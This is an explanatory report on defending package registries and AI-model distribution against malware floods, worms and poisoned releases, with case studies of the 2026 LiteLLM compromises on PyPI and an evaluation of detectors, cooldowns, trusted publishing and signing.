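Registries faced floods of packages well before agents could run them. On March 28, 2024, PyPI stopped accepting new accounts and new projects for about ten hours because of a malware campaign. The security company Check Point counted more than 500 malicious packages. Each came from its own account, and most had names that looked like misspellings of popular libraries. A developer who mistyped a library's name could have installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

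The flood on npm in 2025 was far larger and had a different purpose. A cryptocurrency project called Tea had offered open-source developers rewards based partly on how many other packages depended on theirs. Spammers published nearly empty packages that listed one another as dependencies, so that each appeared to be in use. Researchers at Amazon counted more than 150,000 of them by November 2025. One script could publish a new package about every seven seconds, or some 12,000 a day. The packages filled the registry and its search results with junk, but they did not steal anything from the people who installed them.

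The floods differ most in how many accounts the attackers used. Another campaign on PyPI falls in between, with more than 250 new accounts that published over 1,500 projects, according to PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025). For npm, the table uses a group of packages that the security company Endor Labs traced to particular accounts.

| Flood | Packages | Accounts | Packages per account |
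|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI, March 2024 | more than 500 | one for each package | 1 |
| PyPI, inbox.ru, 2025 | more than 1,500 | more than 250 | about 6 |
| npm, one group, 2025 | more than 43,000 | at least 11 | up to about 3,900 |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | more than 2,000 | no agreed figure | unknown |

A limit on what one account can publish would have crippled the npm flood and done nothing at all about the first one.

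### Closing registration

The quickest response is to stop accepting new accounts. Staff can then block the accounts already involved and delete their packages, and the attackers can't create new accounts to replace the blocked ones. At RubyGems, the spam had stopped by the next day. Existing users could still install and publish packages, so most Ruby users probably didn't notice.

Closing sign-ups turns away every newcomer who wants an account. People who only install packages don't need one, but someone who has just finished a first library has to wait. PyPI's suspension in 2024 also stopped established developers from starting new projects. At the 2025 rate of about 350 new projects a day, a ten-hour suspension of that kind would delay around 150 of them. Stopping a malware campaign justifies a delay that small, as long as it doesn't happen every week.

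Closing registration only delays an attack, so the registry has to change something before it reopens. Besides tightening its limit on new accounts, RubyGems planned to add a web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests before they reach the site. The agents still published 83 packages in three hours on June 18, about 28 an hour, or two-thirds of the average rate during the flood. They may have used accounts they already had, or spread the packages over enough accounts to stay below any limit that honest publishers could tolerate.

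### Checking email addresses

A registry can instead be more selective about who signs up. PyPI accepts any valid email address in principle, but disposable addresses are a problem. Websites give them out for free, and they work just long enough to receive a confirmation link. Until recently, PyPI checked the domain of each new address (the part after the @ sign) against a public list of disposable email providers and its own list of prohibited domains, and rejected the registration if the domain was on either.

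Such a list treats all users of an email provider the same. In June 2024, PyPI prohibited outlook.com and hotmail.com addresses after a malware campaign had used them to register accounts in bulk. Both domains belong to Microsoft's free email service, one of the largest in the world. For the next 28 months, nobody could open a PyPI account with an address at either domain or add one to an existing account.

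PyPI acknowledges in *Checking email reputation, and allowing Outlook again* (2026) that its Outlook ban blocked legitimate users, but doesn't say how many. Most of them could presumably have signed up with another address, but so could the attackers. The inbox.ru campaign a year later, which PyPI also answered with a domain ban, shows how little such bans achieve against attackers who can choose their email provider.

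The ban on Outlook addresses ended in October 2026, when PyPI announced a more precise check. PyPI now sends any address that passes the two lists to an outside company, UserCheck, which reports whether it is disposable. UserCheck also looks for throwaway aliases at ordinary providers, which a list of domains would miss. If it reports that a whole domain is disposable, PyPI automatically adds the domain to its own list, and the next attempt to use that domain fails without another query. Staff and volunteers used to make these decisions, which took time. PyPI considers speed more important now that attacks can run autonomously.

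In its first month, the check led PyPI to block 62 domains and refuse more than 120 attempts to use a disposable address at an otherwise acceptable provider. The vast majority of addresses passed. That is about two domains and four attempts a day, too few to show how the check would cope with a flood. PyPI doesn't say how many honest users it has refused. Those most likely to be refused are people who use an alias for privacy, since an address that forwards to a hidden mailbox can look much like a disposable one. They can complain through PyPI's support tracker or by email.

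An attacker with ordinary mailboxes may still get through. The contact address in the RubyGems package was a Gmail address, and if the agents also signed up with Gmail, a check for disposable addresses might well have let them pass. PyPI also now depends on another company, UserCheck, to judge addresses correctly and to keep donating the service.

### Limits on new projects

A registry can also cap how many new projects each account creates. According to PyPI's *Higher limits for organization projects* (2026), an organisation can create up to ten a day, and a personal account fewer. The cap applies only to new projects, so developers can still release new versions of existing ones.

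To publish N packages in D days under a cap of L a day, an attacker needs at least

N / (L × D)

accounts. For the RubyGems flood, with N = 2,000, D = 2 and PyPI's higher cap of L = 10, that comes to 100 accounts. Even if the registry demanded a phone number for each, 100 American ones would cost about $26 at the price the Cambridge researchers found. The cap does more against token farming. A script that publishes 12,000 packages a day would need 1,200 accounts to keep going at that speed, and since each package earns very little, the extra work could make the scheme unprofitable.

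A cap hinders developers who split a large piece of software into many small packages and want to publish them all on the same day. PyPI's higher allowance for organisations helps companies and established communities. A single developer will have to spread publication over several days, which is a minor inconvenience.

### Detecting look-alike names

Registries can also check for misspelled names like those in the 2024 campaign, regardless of the number or age of the accounts involved. When someone registers a new project, the registry compares its name with those of popular projects and looks for common typos, such as a missing letter, a doubled letter or two swapped letters. PyPI already ignores case and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops as the same character, so nobody can register a name that differs from an existing one only in these ways.

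A common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one name into another. If swapping two adjacent letters counts as one change, "reqeusts" is at distance 1 from "requests", a very popular Python library. An eight-letter name has more than 600 such names at distance 1, assuming that names consist of letters, digits and hyphens. For the thousand most popular packages, the total is several hundred thousand, far too many for staff to reserve in advance, but a computer can check each new name almost instantly when it comes in.

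PyPI flags suspicious names for staff review instead of rejecting them, which seems right given how many legitimate names are similar. The Python packages attr and attrs, for example, are unrelated. Short names cause the most trouble, because a large share of possible four-letter names are only one letter away from an existing one. An automatic ban would force many honest developers to rename their projects. With flagging, most of the burden falls on the reviewers, and an attacker who registers 500 look-alikes at once can still overwhelm them.

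The check would have flagged much of the 2024 campaign but missed most of the RubyGems flood, because a name made of "oai" and a string of digits doesn't resemble any popular library. It also doesn't apply to a poisoned release of a popular package, which has the correct name and comes from an account the registry has trusted for years.

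## Finding and quarantining malware on PyPI: the LiteLLM releases of March 2026

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM is a Python library that sends a program's requests to AI models from many companies, so developers can switch between models without rewriting the program. Developers and their build systems were installing it 15 to 20 million times a week. Machines that run LiteLLM usually hold API keys for several AI providers, which makes the library an attractive target for thieves.

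### How the attackers got in

The attack began with Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM's automated build used to check software for known weaknesses. The build did not fix which version of Trivy it used, and it picked up one that attackers had compromised. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that every step of the build shared one environment, which also held the access token for uploading to PyPI. Trivy could therefore read the token, even though it did not need it.

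The token let the attackers upload to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code. They uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both contained a program that collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from the machine it ran on and sent them to a server with an address resembling LiteLLM's.

The attackers also published poisoned releases of telnyx, the Python library of a phone and messaging company, after the same compromise of Trivy.

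### The exposure time

PyPI's *Incident Report* gives these times for the two packages:

| | LiteLLM | telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total exposure time | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |
| What led to the quarantine | review by staff | automatic rule |

The first report about LiteLLM came from FutureSearch, a company that uses the library in its own product. A plugin in the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM on an engineer's machine as an indirect dependency, and the machine then crashed. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the crash came from a bug that made the malware keep starting new copies of itself. The engineer traced the cause with the help of Claude Code. Without the bug, the malware would have gone unnoticed on that machine,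 at least for a while.

People also tried to warn each other on LiteLLM's GitHub page. Hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam, and someone used the owner's account to close it. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled that account too. The spam attack was small, but it came when users most needed to find the warning.

The poisoned releases had more than 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes before the quarantine, or about 780 a minute. PyPI used this number to estimate how many installs were "unpinned", meaning that the developer had not fixed a version and the installer fetched the latest one. LiteLLM has about 1,700 installs a minute in an average week, so roughly 40–50% of installs were unpinned. The true share may be somewhat lower, because March 24 was a Tuesday and build systems are probably busier on weekdays.

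Sources also disagree about the exposure time. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the releases were available for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch (2026) counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI runs the registry and quarantined the releases. If the shorter time is right, fewer people downloaded the malware, but at about 1,000 downloads a minute the unpinned share would be closer to 60%.

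The number of victims is unknown. The 119,000 downloads represent far fewer organisations because build systems download packages repeatedly, but build machines often hold valuable credentials, as LiteLLM's own did. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because the image uses fixed versions of its dependencies.

FutureSearch also looked at 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88% allowed the poisoned versions. This is less serious than it sounds, because libraries normally accept a range of versions so that developers can combine them, and developers are expected to pin exact versions in the finished application.

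LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases until March 30 and moved to trusted publishing. It had another compromised release in October, which the next section covers. Neither incident seems to have driven many users away. pepy.tech's *litellm* (2026) shows 114 million downloads in the 30 days to early December, while the weekly figures from March work out to between 64 and 86 million per 30 days.

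### From report to quarantine

PyPI relies mainly on outsiders to find malware. Security researchers scan new uploads on their own machines and report what they find through a dedicated channel. Other users can press a "Report project as malware" button on a project's page if they are logged in. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) explains that requiring a login lets PyPI track reports and prevent abuse. Thirteen users reported LiteLLM with the button, and PyPI credits them with speeding up its response.

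Staff then review the report. Until August 2024, they mainly dealt with malware by deleting the whole project, which is very hard to undo, so they had to be sure before they acted. Now they can quarantine a project first and investigate afterwards. A quarantined project disappears from the index that installers use and its owner can't change it, but an administrator can restore it later. According to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024), administrators quarantined about 140 projects in the first few months and restored only one. Its owner had broken PyPI's rules by deliberately making the code hard to read, and corrected this when asked.

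PyPI can also quarantine a project automatically when enough credible reports come in. The rule it proposed in 2024 required two reports, at least one of them from a trusted researcher, no matter how many ordinary users reported the project. Without a restriction like this, someone with a few Sybil accounts could take a competitor's library off PyPI by reporting it. The rule in use by March 2026 may differ in detail, but it still gives extra weight to trusted reporters. Under the 2024 proposal, the 13 users who reported LiteLLM could not have triggered a quarantine by themselves.

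The automatic rule quarantined telnyx, but it took 45 minutes longer from first report to quarantine than for LiteLLM. The rule acts only once it has enough reports, so most of that time was presumably spent waiting for another trusted reporter. Its advantage is that it works at night and on weekends. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI still has only one full-time safety engineer, helped by a few volunteers.

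Quarantining a popular library by mistake would disrupt many users. PyPI designed quarantine to cover a whole project because most malicious projects contain a single release and nothing of value. It put off building quarantine for individual releases, reasoning that malware rarely appeared in established projects, as it did in LiteLLM. If the 2024 design still applied in March 2026, the quarantine also blocked LiteLLM's clean releases. The library is normally installed 1,700 times a minute.

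How quickly PyPI needs to act also depends on the package. It handles most malware reports within four hours, which is fast for a misspelled package that hardly anyone installs. At the rate people downloaded the poisoned LiteLLM releases, four hours would mean about 190,000 downloads, and a full day more than a million. The workload is also growing. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counts more than 2,800 malware reports since the previous year's conference, compared with just over 2,000 in 2025, and describes attacks as moving from misspelled names to widely used packages.

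### Why PyPI doesn't simply scan everything

Malware makes up a very small share of uploads, so if a registry scanned every upload and blocked whatever looked malicious, most of the uploads it blocked would be harmless, even with an accurate scanner.

The following example is an illustration, not a measurement. PyPI receives about 10,700 files a day. Suppose 5 or 6 of them are malicious, which is roughly the number of malware reports a day in 2025. A scanner that catches every malicious file but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones raises about 107 false alarms a day. If n is the number of files, m the number of malicious ones, r the share of malware the scanner catches and f the share of harmless files it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

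mr / (mr + (n − m)f).

With n = 10,700, m = 5.5, r = 1 and f = 0.01, the share of alarms that are real is 5.5 / 112.5, or about 5%, even though the scanner classifies 99% of files correctly. Cutting f to 0.001 would reduce false alarms to about 11 a day, and a third of all alarms would then be real.

PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms, according to *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites interviews in which PyPI's maintainers said they could spend about 20 minutes a week checking alerts. At one minute each, the 107 daily alarms in the example would take more than 12 hours a week.

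### What recent detectors can do

Montaruli and colleagues built a detector that scores packages with a trained classifier instead of a language model. The classifier uses counts of features in a package's code, such as calls that run commands or contact the internet and strings that look encoded. The operator can choose the score that triggers an alarm. The researchers tested the detector on 91,949 releases that appeared on PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025. Of these, 216 were malicious, or 5.8 a day, which is close to the number in the example.

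| Maximum false-positive rate | False alarms | Malware caught | Malware missed | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,152 | 196 | 20 | 2% |
| 1% | 781 | 180 | 36 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 81 | 92 | 124 | 53% |
| 0.05% | 35 | 77 | 139 | 69% |

At the 0.1% setting, PyPI's staff would get about two false alarms and two or three real ones a day, which they could handle. But the detector would miss more than half of the malware. The true number of misses is probably higher, because the count includes only malware that somebody eventually found.

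A company can use a much more sensitive setting because it checks only the packages it uses. Montaruli and colleagues ran the detector on 584 libraries used by a large software company, with the maximum false-positive rate set at 10%. In 37 days it raised 46 false alarms, a little over one a day. None of the libraries came under attack in that time, so the trial measured false alarms but not how much malware the detector would catch at such a company.

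Detectors also do worse on PyPI than in the laboratory. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best version caught about 95% of the malware in a standard test collection, but only about 69% in an earlier live trial. When the researchers disguised the malicious code in the test collection without changing what it did, a detector without special training caught only 24% of it. Training on disguised examples raised that to 87%. Attackers on PyPI don't seem to disguise their code much yet, since only about a quarter of the malware found in the live trial used these techniques.

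The evidence is mixed on whether language models raise fewer false alarms because they can read code for its purpose. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 10 malicious and 93 harmless files, with various prompts and settings. The models rarely missed malware, but in 51% of the set-ups more than half of the alarms were false. Results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, with several models going from perfect scores to nearly useless ones.

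The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, made almost no mistakes under any prompt, but a sample of 93 harmless files is too small to show that it would suit PyPI. A scanner that wrongly flags 3% of harmless files would have about a 6% chance of getting all 93 right, and it would raise more than 300 false alarms a day on PyPI. Current models are well ahead of those in the study and would very likely do better. Ryan and colleagues recommend using language models to pick out suspicious packages for a person to review.

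*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports far fewer false alarms for PyGuard, a system that uses a language model to learn from the mistakes of older detectors. Those detectors wrongly flag 15–30% of legitimate packages. PyGuard raised 2 false alarms in a test where they raised about 2,000, and it later found 219 unknown malicious packages in real use. If it did as well on PyPI's daily uploads, false alarms would no longer be the main obstacle. The drop from 95% to 69% in the other study is a good reason to wait for a live trial before relying on that performance.

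These tests provide little evidence about cases like LiteLLM. Malicious packages tend to be tiny. The median in the collection that Ryan and colleagues used was 36 lines, and the harmless files they used had at most 260. A poisoned release, by contrast, hides a few harmful lines in a large, otherwise legitimate library. Comparing the release with its public source code might work better, since version 1.82.8 had no counterpart on GitHub.

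npm has decided to scan everything anyway. It now holds each new release for 5 to 15 minutes while an automated system checks it. In September 2026, four packages got through with a worm whose exact checksum had been public for months, as Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports. Comparing checksums is about the easiest job a scanner has, and produces practically no false alarms. The failure was probably in how npm ran the system and not in the difficulty of detection.

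### Worms that steal their own upload tokens

The worm that got past npm's scanner belongs to a family called Shai-Hulud. These worms automate what happened to LiteLLM, where a compromised tool exposed the token for the next package.

When a developer installs an infected package, the worm searches the machine for access tokens. NCSC NZ's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) describes how it then logs in to npm as that developer, adds itself to the developer's other packages and publishes new versions of them. People who install those versions lose their tokens too, so the worm spreads without the attacker doing anything after the first package. It keeps growing as long as each infected package leads, on average, to more than one other infected package before the registry removes it. Halving the exposure time therefore does more than halve the damage, because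 it can stop the growth.

The first outbreak, in September 2025, compromised more than 500 packages, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). In November a second version reached 796 packages with over 20 million weekly downloads, according to a count by the security company Datadog cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). This version could also destroy the user's files if it found no way to spread or send out the stolen credentials.

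A variant called Mini Shai-Hulud followed in April and May 2026 and spread to PyPI. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* (2026) reports that the May 11 wave affected more than 170 packages across the two registries. Later that month, attackers used a single hijacked account to publish 639 malicious versions in one hour, according to Woollacott. No team of human reviewers could keep up with more than ten malicious versions a minute.

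ChainDrop, a variant from August 2026, began with the account of one maintainer of keyv, a small storage library. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports more than 430 compromised packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher number on the same day. The two billion total counts many installs three times, because three of the packages have about 550 million installs a month each and installing one usually brings in the others. It also covers all versions of the packages over a month, though the poisoned versions were available for only part of that time.

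### Measures that buy time

Both the worms and the LiteLLM attackers depended on people installing a new release before anyone had removed it. A cooldown is an installer setting that counters this by ignoring releases younger than a set age, such as three days. The Python installers pip and uv both support cooldowns. PyPI recommends applying one to the whole machine, so that it also covers indirect dependencies like the one that brought LiteLLM to FutureSearch. Dependabot, GitHub's service that proposes dependency updates, has used a three-day cooldown by default since July 14, 2026, according to *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026).

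A three-day cooldown would have been more than long enough for LiteLLM and telnyx, which PyPI quarantined within four hours. It would still miss some attacks, because the slowest reports in 2025 took PyPI four days to resolve, and an attacker can write malware that stays inactive for a week. There is no good measurement yet of how many attacks cooldowns prevent. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) examines who uses them and leaves their effectiveness to future research.

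A lock file protects an application between updates. It lists the exact version of every dependency together with a checksum of each file, and the installer refuses anything that doesn't match. An application with a lock file from March 23 would have kept installing the clean LiteLLM release throughout the attack. But developers have to update the lock file eventually, and one who did so on the morning of March 24 would have locked in the malware. A cooldown complements the lock file by protecting the application during updates.

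The checksums matter because a version number alone did not guarantee the same files. PyPI used to let projects add files to a release of any age, so an attacker with a stolen token could have added a poisoned file to a version people had trusted for years. Some installers would have chosen it over the original. Since July 8, 2026, PyPI has refused new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI knows of no attack that used this method and suggests that attackers hadn't realised it was possible (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026).

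Developers had discussed such a rule since January 2024, but it stalled because some projects add files to old releases when a new version of Python comes out. The LiteLLM attack revived the discussion. PyPI then checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found only 56 that had added files for Python 3.14 to releases more than 14 days old. Those projects now have to publish a new version instead, which seems a minor inconvenience.

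npm has restricted what a package can do on arrival. Many packages include a script that runs during installation, for example to compile code for the user's machine, and malware has often used these scripts. Since version 12, released on the same day as PyPI's change, the npm installer skips them for dependencies unless the project has approved them. This stops the malware from running on the machine of someone who installs a package and never uses it.

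Blocking install scripts protects a machine only until a program loads the package. It would not have stopped LiteLLM 1.82.7, which had the malicious code in the library itself. Of the 92 malicious packages that Montaruli and colleagues caught at the 0.1% setting, only 35 had the malicious code in the installation file. Attackers who now rely on install scripts can move their code elsewhere without much trouble.

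### Two objections to cooldowns

One objection is that cooldowns work only because other people don't use them. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware because a machine installed it within the first hour or so and crashed. If everyone had waited three days, the crash would have come three days later, when everyone's cooldown expired.

Researchers' scanners download new releases as soon as they appear, so finding malware doesn't depend only on its victims. OSV (2026), a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, lists a finding on LiteLLM 1.82.8 from OpenSSF's automated analysis, timestamped 11:15 UTC, 23 minutes after the upload. Accounts of when the quarantine began differ, but all put it later. Reports from trusted researchers were enough to trigger the quarantine of telnyx. Both cases suggest that scanners would find many poisoned releases even if nobody installed them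 early, although two cases are not many, and users' reports did help with LiteLLM. Some people will always install the latest version immediately. Cooldowns leave them to take the risk for everyone else, which is a little unfair but doesn't make them any worse off than before.

The other objection is that a cooldown delays security fixes. A developer who waits three days for a fix is meanwhile running software with a known vulnerability that attackers may already be exploiting. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, therefore exempt security updates from the cooldown, and pip and uv users can turn it off for a single installation.

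The exemption works only if the tool can identify a release as a security fix. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which examined Java libraries on Maven Central, found that some fixes come out before the vulnerability is public. At that point they look like routine updates, so a cooldown would delay them. But the study also found that most projects don't install these fixes before the disclosure anyway, because they update on their own schedule, so three more days make little difference to them. The delay mainly affects projects that let Dependabot propose every new version. These projects adopted fixes fastest in the study, but few developers have set up Dependabot this way.

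## Proof of origin: signed releases on PyPI and signed models

Provenance is where a release came from, and a computer can check it in a fraction of a second, whereas a cooldown gives other people time to find out what the release does. PyPI offers trusted publishing and attestations for checking provenance. LiteLLM is a good test of what these tools can do, because it adopted trusted publishing after the attack of March 2026 and attackers still published a poisoned release through it in October.

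### How trusted publishing works

An attacker who copies an access token from a project's build service can wait for months before using it. Trusted publishing does away with the stored token. With GitHub as the build service, it works like this:

1. An owner of the project tells PyPI once which GitHub repository and which workflow may publish it. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs, for example to build and upload a release.
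2. Each time the workflow runs, it can ask GitHub for an identity token. This is a short message, signed with GitHub's key, that contains the names of the repository and workflow, an expiry time and a unique number.
3. The workflow sends the identity token to PyPI. PyPI checks GitHub's signature, the expiry time and the unique number, and compares the names with the ones the owner registered.
4. If everything matches, PyPI issues an upload token that works only for this project and expires after 15 minutes.
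5. The workflow uploads the files with this token.

A stolen upload token will therefore usually expire before the thief uses it. But a malicious program running inside the publishing job can request its own token, so trusted publishing alone might not have stopped the compromised Trivy. The job that uploads the release should run nothing else. PyPI also recommends requiring a person to approve each release on GitHub.

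The unique number in step 3 prevents anyone from using an identity token twice. In PyPI's second security audit, the security company Trail of Bits found a gap in this check. PyPI stored each number until five seconds after the token expired, but accepted tokens up to 30 seconds after they expired, so a copied token would have been accepted again during the 25 seconds in between. The auditors rated the flaw as hard to exploit, and PyPI now stores the numbers for longer than it accepts the tokens.

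Another flaw, which they considered more serious, let any member of an organisation on PyPI invite new owners, although only its managers should have been able to. Trusted publishing depends on who controls a project on PyPI, because that person can register a different workflow. PyPI has fixed this flaw too.

### How an attestation works

Trusted publishing proves to PyPI where an upload comes from, but anyone who later downloads the file must still trust PyPI about its origin. An attestation lets them check the origin independently. PyPI's attestations use Sigstore, a free public signing service.

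The workflow computes the file's SHA-256 checksum. It generates a new private and public key, and sends the public key to Sigstore along with an identity token from GitHub. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow for ten minutes. The workflow uses the private key to sign a statement containing the file's name and checksum, and then deletes the key. In older signing systems, a developer had to guard one private key for years, and many lost it or let it expire.

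The certificate expires within minutes, but people may install the file for years. Sigstore therefore enters each signature in a public log with the time, and a checker accepts an expired certificate if the log shows that it was valid at the time of signing. The log is a tree of checksums in which each node is the checksum of the two below it. If anyone changed an old entry, the checksum at the top would change as well. To prove that a particular signature is in a log of N entries, Sigstore has to supply only about

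log₂ N

checksums. For a billion entries that is 30 checksums, or slightly less than a kilobyte.

PyPI verifies an attestation when it receives the upload and then publishes it next to the file. An installer could repeat the check by computing the file's checksum and verifying the signature, the certificate and the log entry. It would also have to compare the repository in the certificate with the one it expects, because a valid signature from an unknown repository proves very little. The hard part is determining which repository to expect. The installer could get this from the previous release or from the application's lock file.

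### Who signs and who checks

In 2025, 17% of uploads to PyPI, or about 660,000 files, carried an attestation. More than 20% of files came through trusted publishers, according to PyPI. More than 50,000 projects were using trusted publishing, fewer than half the number created on PyPI in 2025 alone. These figures count a file from an abandoned experiment the same as one from a library with millions of users, so they don't measure what share of downloads has provenance.

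The usual Python installers, pip and uv, don't check attestations by default, but they do check the checksums in a lock file. Schütze (2026) points out in *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks* that this check happens before the installer runs any downloaded code and would protect users even if someone broke into PyPI itself. But it doesn't help with the first installation or an update, when the developer has no earlier file to compare against.

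Installers can't simply demand an attestation for everything, because an application depends on so many packages. Suppose 99% of packages had one, spread at random. The chance that all 100 dependencies of an application had one would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so nearly two-thirds of such applications would fail to install. A more practical rule would be to refuse a release without an attestation only if the project's earlier releases had one.

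For now, PyPI shows this information to people. On November 6, 2026, it announced redesigned project pages with a security tab, which shows whether a release has full provenance or none. PyPI (2026) lists four warnings for the cases in between:

| Warning | What it points to |
|---|---|
| Incomplete provenance | Some files in the release have an attestation and others don't |
| Inconsistent provenance | Files in the same release come from different sources |
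| Change of provenance | The release comes from a different source than earlier ones |
| Loss of provenance | Earlier releases had attestations and this one doesn't |

The design follows a style guide for attestations that PyPI and OpenSSF worked on together (OpenSSF, *Clearer Security Signals*, 2026). It is meant to help developers check where a package came from before they install it (Pogorelec, *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*, 2026). This will help someone choosing a new library, but it will do much less for updates, since few developers open a project's page before each one and build systems never do. Most downloads of the poisoned LiteLLM releases in March probably came from build systems, where nobody would have seen a warning.

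The warning about lost provenance suits attacks like the one on LiteLLM in March, which bypassed the project's workflow. But it would have worked only if earlier releases had attestations, and LiteLLM didn't adopt trusted publishing until after the attack.

### The LiteLLM release of October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing, moved its release workflow to a separate repository and began signing its Docker images, according to Park's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). On October 21, attackers used this new system to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0. It stole credentials from the machines that installed it, as the March releases had, and also opened a back door.

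*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May 27, when someone mistakenly published a file containing the master key to LiteLLM's experimental platform for AI agents that proposed changes to code on GitHub. The company noticed quickly, removed the file, and put the key on a list for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

The attackers used the key on October 10, more than four months later. On the platform they found a GitHub access token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The agents needed permission to propose changes, but this token let them do anything the owner could. GitHub didn't ask for a second login factor because the owner had already provided it when creating the token. The attackers then collected two more engineers' tokens.

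They then tried to change the release workflow to fetch LiteLLM's source code from their own repository. They first proposed the change in the ordinary way, but strict approval rules blocked it, so they used the owner's token to turn the rules off.

A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this requirement that week to release more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attackers had tokens for two engineers. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let them remove the requirement anyway, though more conspicuously.

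Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the attackers' repository had the same name as the real one except for an added hyphen. LiteLLM's own system built the malicious version from that repository, signed it and published it at 11:40 UTC, 4:40 in the morning in California. The company found out shortly before 13:00, and the release was off PyPI by 13:23, 1 hour and 43 minutes after its publication. Removing the Docker images took an hour longer because LiteLLM had to wake up the people with access to them. The official Docker image, which had been safe in March, contained the malware this time.

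The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). That is about 475 a minute, compared with 780 in March. The library had also become more popular since then, with about 2,600 downloads a minute in early December. If October was similar, the malicious version accounted for about 18% of installs, compared with 40–50% in March. More users may have begun to pin versions or use cooldowns. The comparison is rough because Wiz and PyPI may count downloads differently.

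About four and a half hours after the upload, the attackers were trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use. Criminals who do this run models at the victim's expense. By October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

### What a check would have shown

The October release very likely carried valid attestations. Cornelißen reports that its signature and origin looked correct, as they would if the real workflow published it. The certificate would have contained the name of LiteLLM's release repository, the same as for earlier releases. An installer that checked attestations would have accepted the files. PyPI's new security tab would probably have shown full provenance without a warning if it had existed two weeks earlier.

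The separate release repository made the attestation less informative. When a project builds and publishes from the repository that holds its source code, the certificate ties the file to that source. LiteLLM's release workflow fetched the source from elsewhere, so the certificate identified the workflow but not the repository the code came from. Sigstore's certificates also contain the exact version of the repository in which the workflow ran. Someone with access to LiteLLM's release repository could have looked up that version and found the changed address, but no ordinary user would do this for an update.

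Comparing the release with the public source code would have worked better. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) compared the checksum of every file in the PyPI source archive with the files on GitHub. One line in a settings file appeared in no public version of LiteLLM, and it made the build add a folder containing the malware to the packages that people install. The source archive did not contain the folder, so comparing the archive alone would have revealed only that line.

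Automating this check would be hard, because LiteLLM's clean releases don't match their source either. The GitHub tag for version 1.107.0 points to code marked as version 1.108.0. The release archive most closely matched a later commit, but still differed from it in five files. Four of these differences were harmless and also appear in the clean version 1.106.2. A checker that rejected every difference would have blocked that version too, and LiteLLM's users would soon have learned to ignore the checker.

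A project can prevent this by making its builds reproducible, so that anyone who builds the same source gets a byte-for-byte identical file. Outsiders can then rebuild a release and compare checksums. Making builds reproducible takes considerable work because build tools tend to insert timestamps and other details that vary between machines.

The simplest protection was still a cooldown. Anyone who waited even a day would have missed the October release entirely.

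### How to sign a model

A model can be much larger than a package. Its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, often fill dozens of files of several gigabytes each, and smaller files hold its settings and vocabulary. Signing each file separately would not be enough, because an attacker could combine a signed settings file from one version with signed parameters from another.

OpenSSF's model-signing specification, which dates from 2025, therefore uses one signature for the whole model. The signing program computes a checksum hᵢ for each file and lists all the names and checksums in a manifest. It combines them into a single checksum,

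H = SHA-256(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ),

where ‖ means joining one after another, and signs the manifest together with H. The manifest takes up a few kilobytes even if the model takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The publisher puts it in a small separate file, so the model itself doesn't change. The publisher can sign through Sigstore, like a PyPI project, or with a key of its own.

Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature, recomputes the checksums and compares them with the manifest. It should refuse the model if a file has changed or is missing. Because some model files can contain code, the check has to come before loading, and the program should also refuse the model if it includes a file that the manifest doesn't list.

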